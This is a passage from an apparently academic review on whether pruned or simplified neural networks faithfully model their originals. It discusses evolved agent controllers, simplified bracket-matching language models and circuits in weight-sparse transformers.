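Failures are more informative than successes when comparing a pruned network with its parent, because two good controllers succeed on most trials whatever their mechanisms. If the two networks each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 trials, and their failures are unrelated, they will still agree on success or failure in about 90.5% of trials, but they will share only two or three failures. If the pruned network works the same way as its parent, they should share most of the 50. They may also share failures because some starting positions are hard for any controller, so the analyst should also compare how the agents fail, such as the direction in which each one misses. If the network has internal noise, running the parent twice on the same trials shows the most agreement to expect.

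Beer's circle-catching agent unexpectedly catches some wider objects, so it would be well suited to a test under unfamiliar conditions. A pruned version could match its score on normal circles and diamonds yet avoid all of those wider objects, which would make it a poor model of the original agent even though it performed the task well.

Nadizar and colleagues tested their robots on 17 new terrains, including steps and slopes. Robots evolved with careful pruning did about as well on average as those evolved without it, so pruning did not make the robots much less adaptable. However, an average can hide differences on individual terrains, and they compared separately evolved groups rather than each network with its own pruned version.

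Pruning may even make a controller more adaptable. Gerum, Erpenbeck and Krauss (2019), in *Sparsity through evolutionary pruning prevents neuronal networks from overfitting*, cut connections at random during evolution and found that the agents coped better with mazes, whereas Nadizar and colleagues found random pruning harmful. Better performance in new mazes is welcome in a robot, but anyone using the pruned network to explain the original would predict successes where the original fails.

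### Simplified language models on new data

A simplified version of a trained network can match the original on familiar data but not elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small two-layer language models on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict the correct closing bracket. They did so perfectly on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, almost perfectly on new patterns, and with about 75% accuracy on sequences with deeper nesting.

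The model compares lists of numbers, called keys and queries, to choose which earlier bracket to attend to. Friedman and colleagues reduced these to the few directions in which they varied most. With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it deviated considerably on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. An analyst who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

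A different simplification caused the opposite error. The original model spreads its attention over several brackets, though nearly all of it usually goes to one. When the team forced all of the attention onto that bracket, the simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new patterns but did slightly better on deeply nested sequences, so the change had removed a weakness of the original along with some of its complexity.

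Keeping only the directions in which a network's internal representation varies most is not pruning, but it can fail for the same reason as a bad choice of weights to delete, because it treats large variation as importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this failure in a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature of its input. With two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until at least four were kept.

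Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models on Java functions and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified models were again less faithful on the unfamiliar languages, especially for predictions that depend on one precise feature, such as matching a bracket. Simplified versions of evolved agents may have the same problem when the agents' behaviour depends on a precise moment or boundary.

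### Sparse models and their circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, combined two kinds of reduction. They first trained language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each part of the model after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remained. As in evolutionary network minimization, small weights are removed while the others continue to adapt, but here a removed weight can return if a later training step makes it large enough.

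They then pruned each sparse model separately for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They used a second training process to search for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. At the same level of performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. When they silenced only the circuit, performance fell severely, so the rest of the model contained no adequate backup.

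The strongest evidence is an error in the unpruned model that could be predicted from one of the circuits. To decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets, the model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If each mark counts as 1, two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 symbols give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model on longer lists than those used to find the circuit, and it did fail to close nested lists correctly.

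The same weakness appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. That is encouraging, but it does not prove that those models count brackets in the same way, since other methods of averaging could also weaken with length. A sparse model is trained from scratch rather than reduced from an existing one, so it relates to an ordinary model as a small evolved controller relates to a larger one evolved separately. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues are training sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between the sparse model's activity and an existing model's. They describe the results as preliminary.

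Another limit is that the team examined only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's work on each. In a few cases they merged components that seemed redundant, which they note can hide real differences. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and the team had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them easy to interpret.

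A circuit of this kind describes only one task, much as the Sussex diagrams covered one behaviour and a few sensors at a time. In the string-closing circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. It therefore examines what each weight does across the model's tasks, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.
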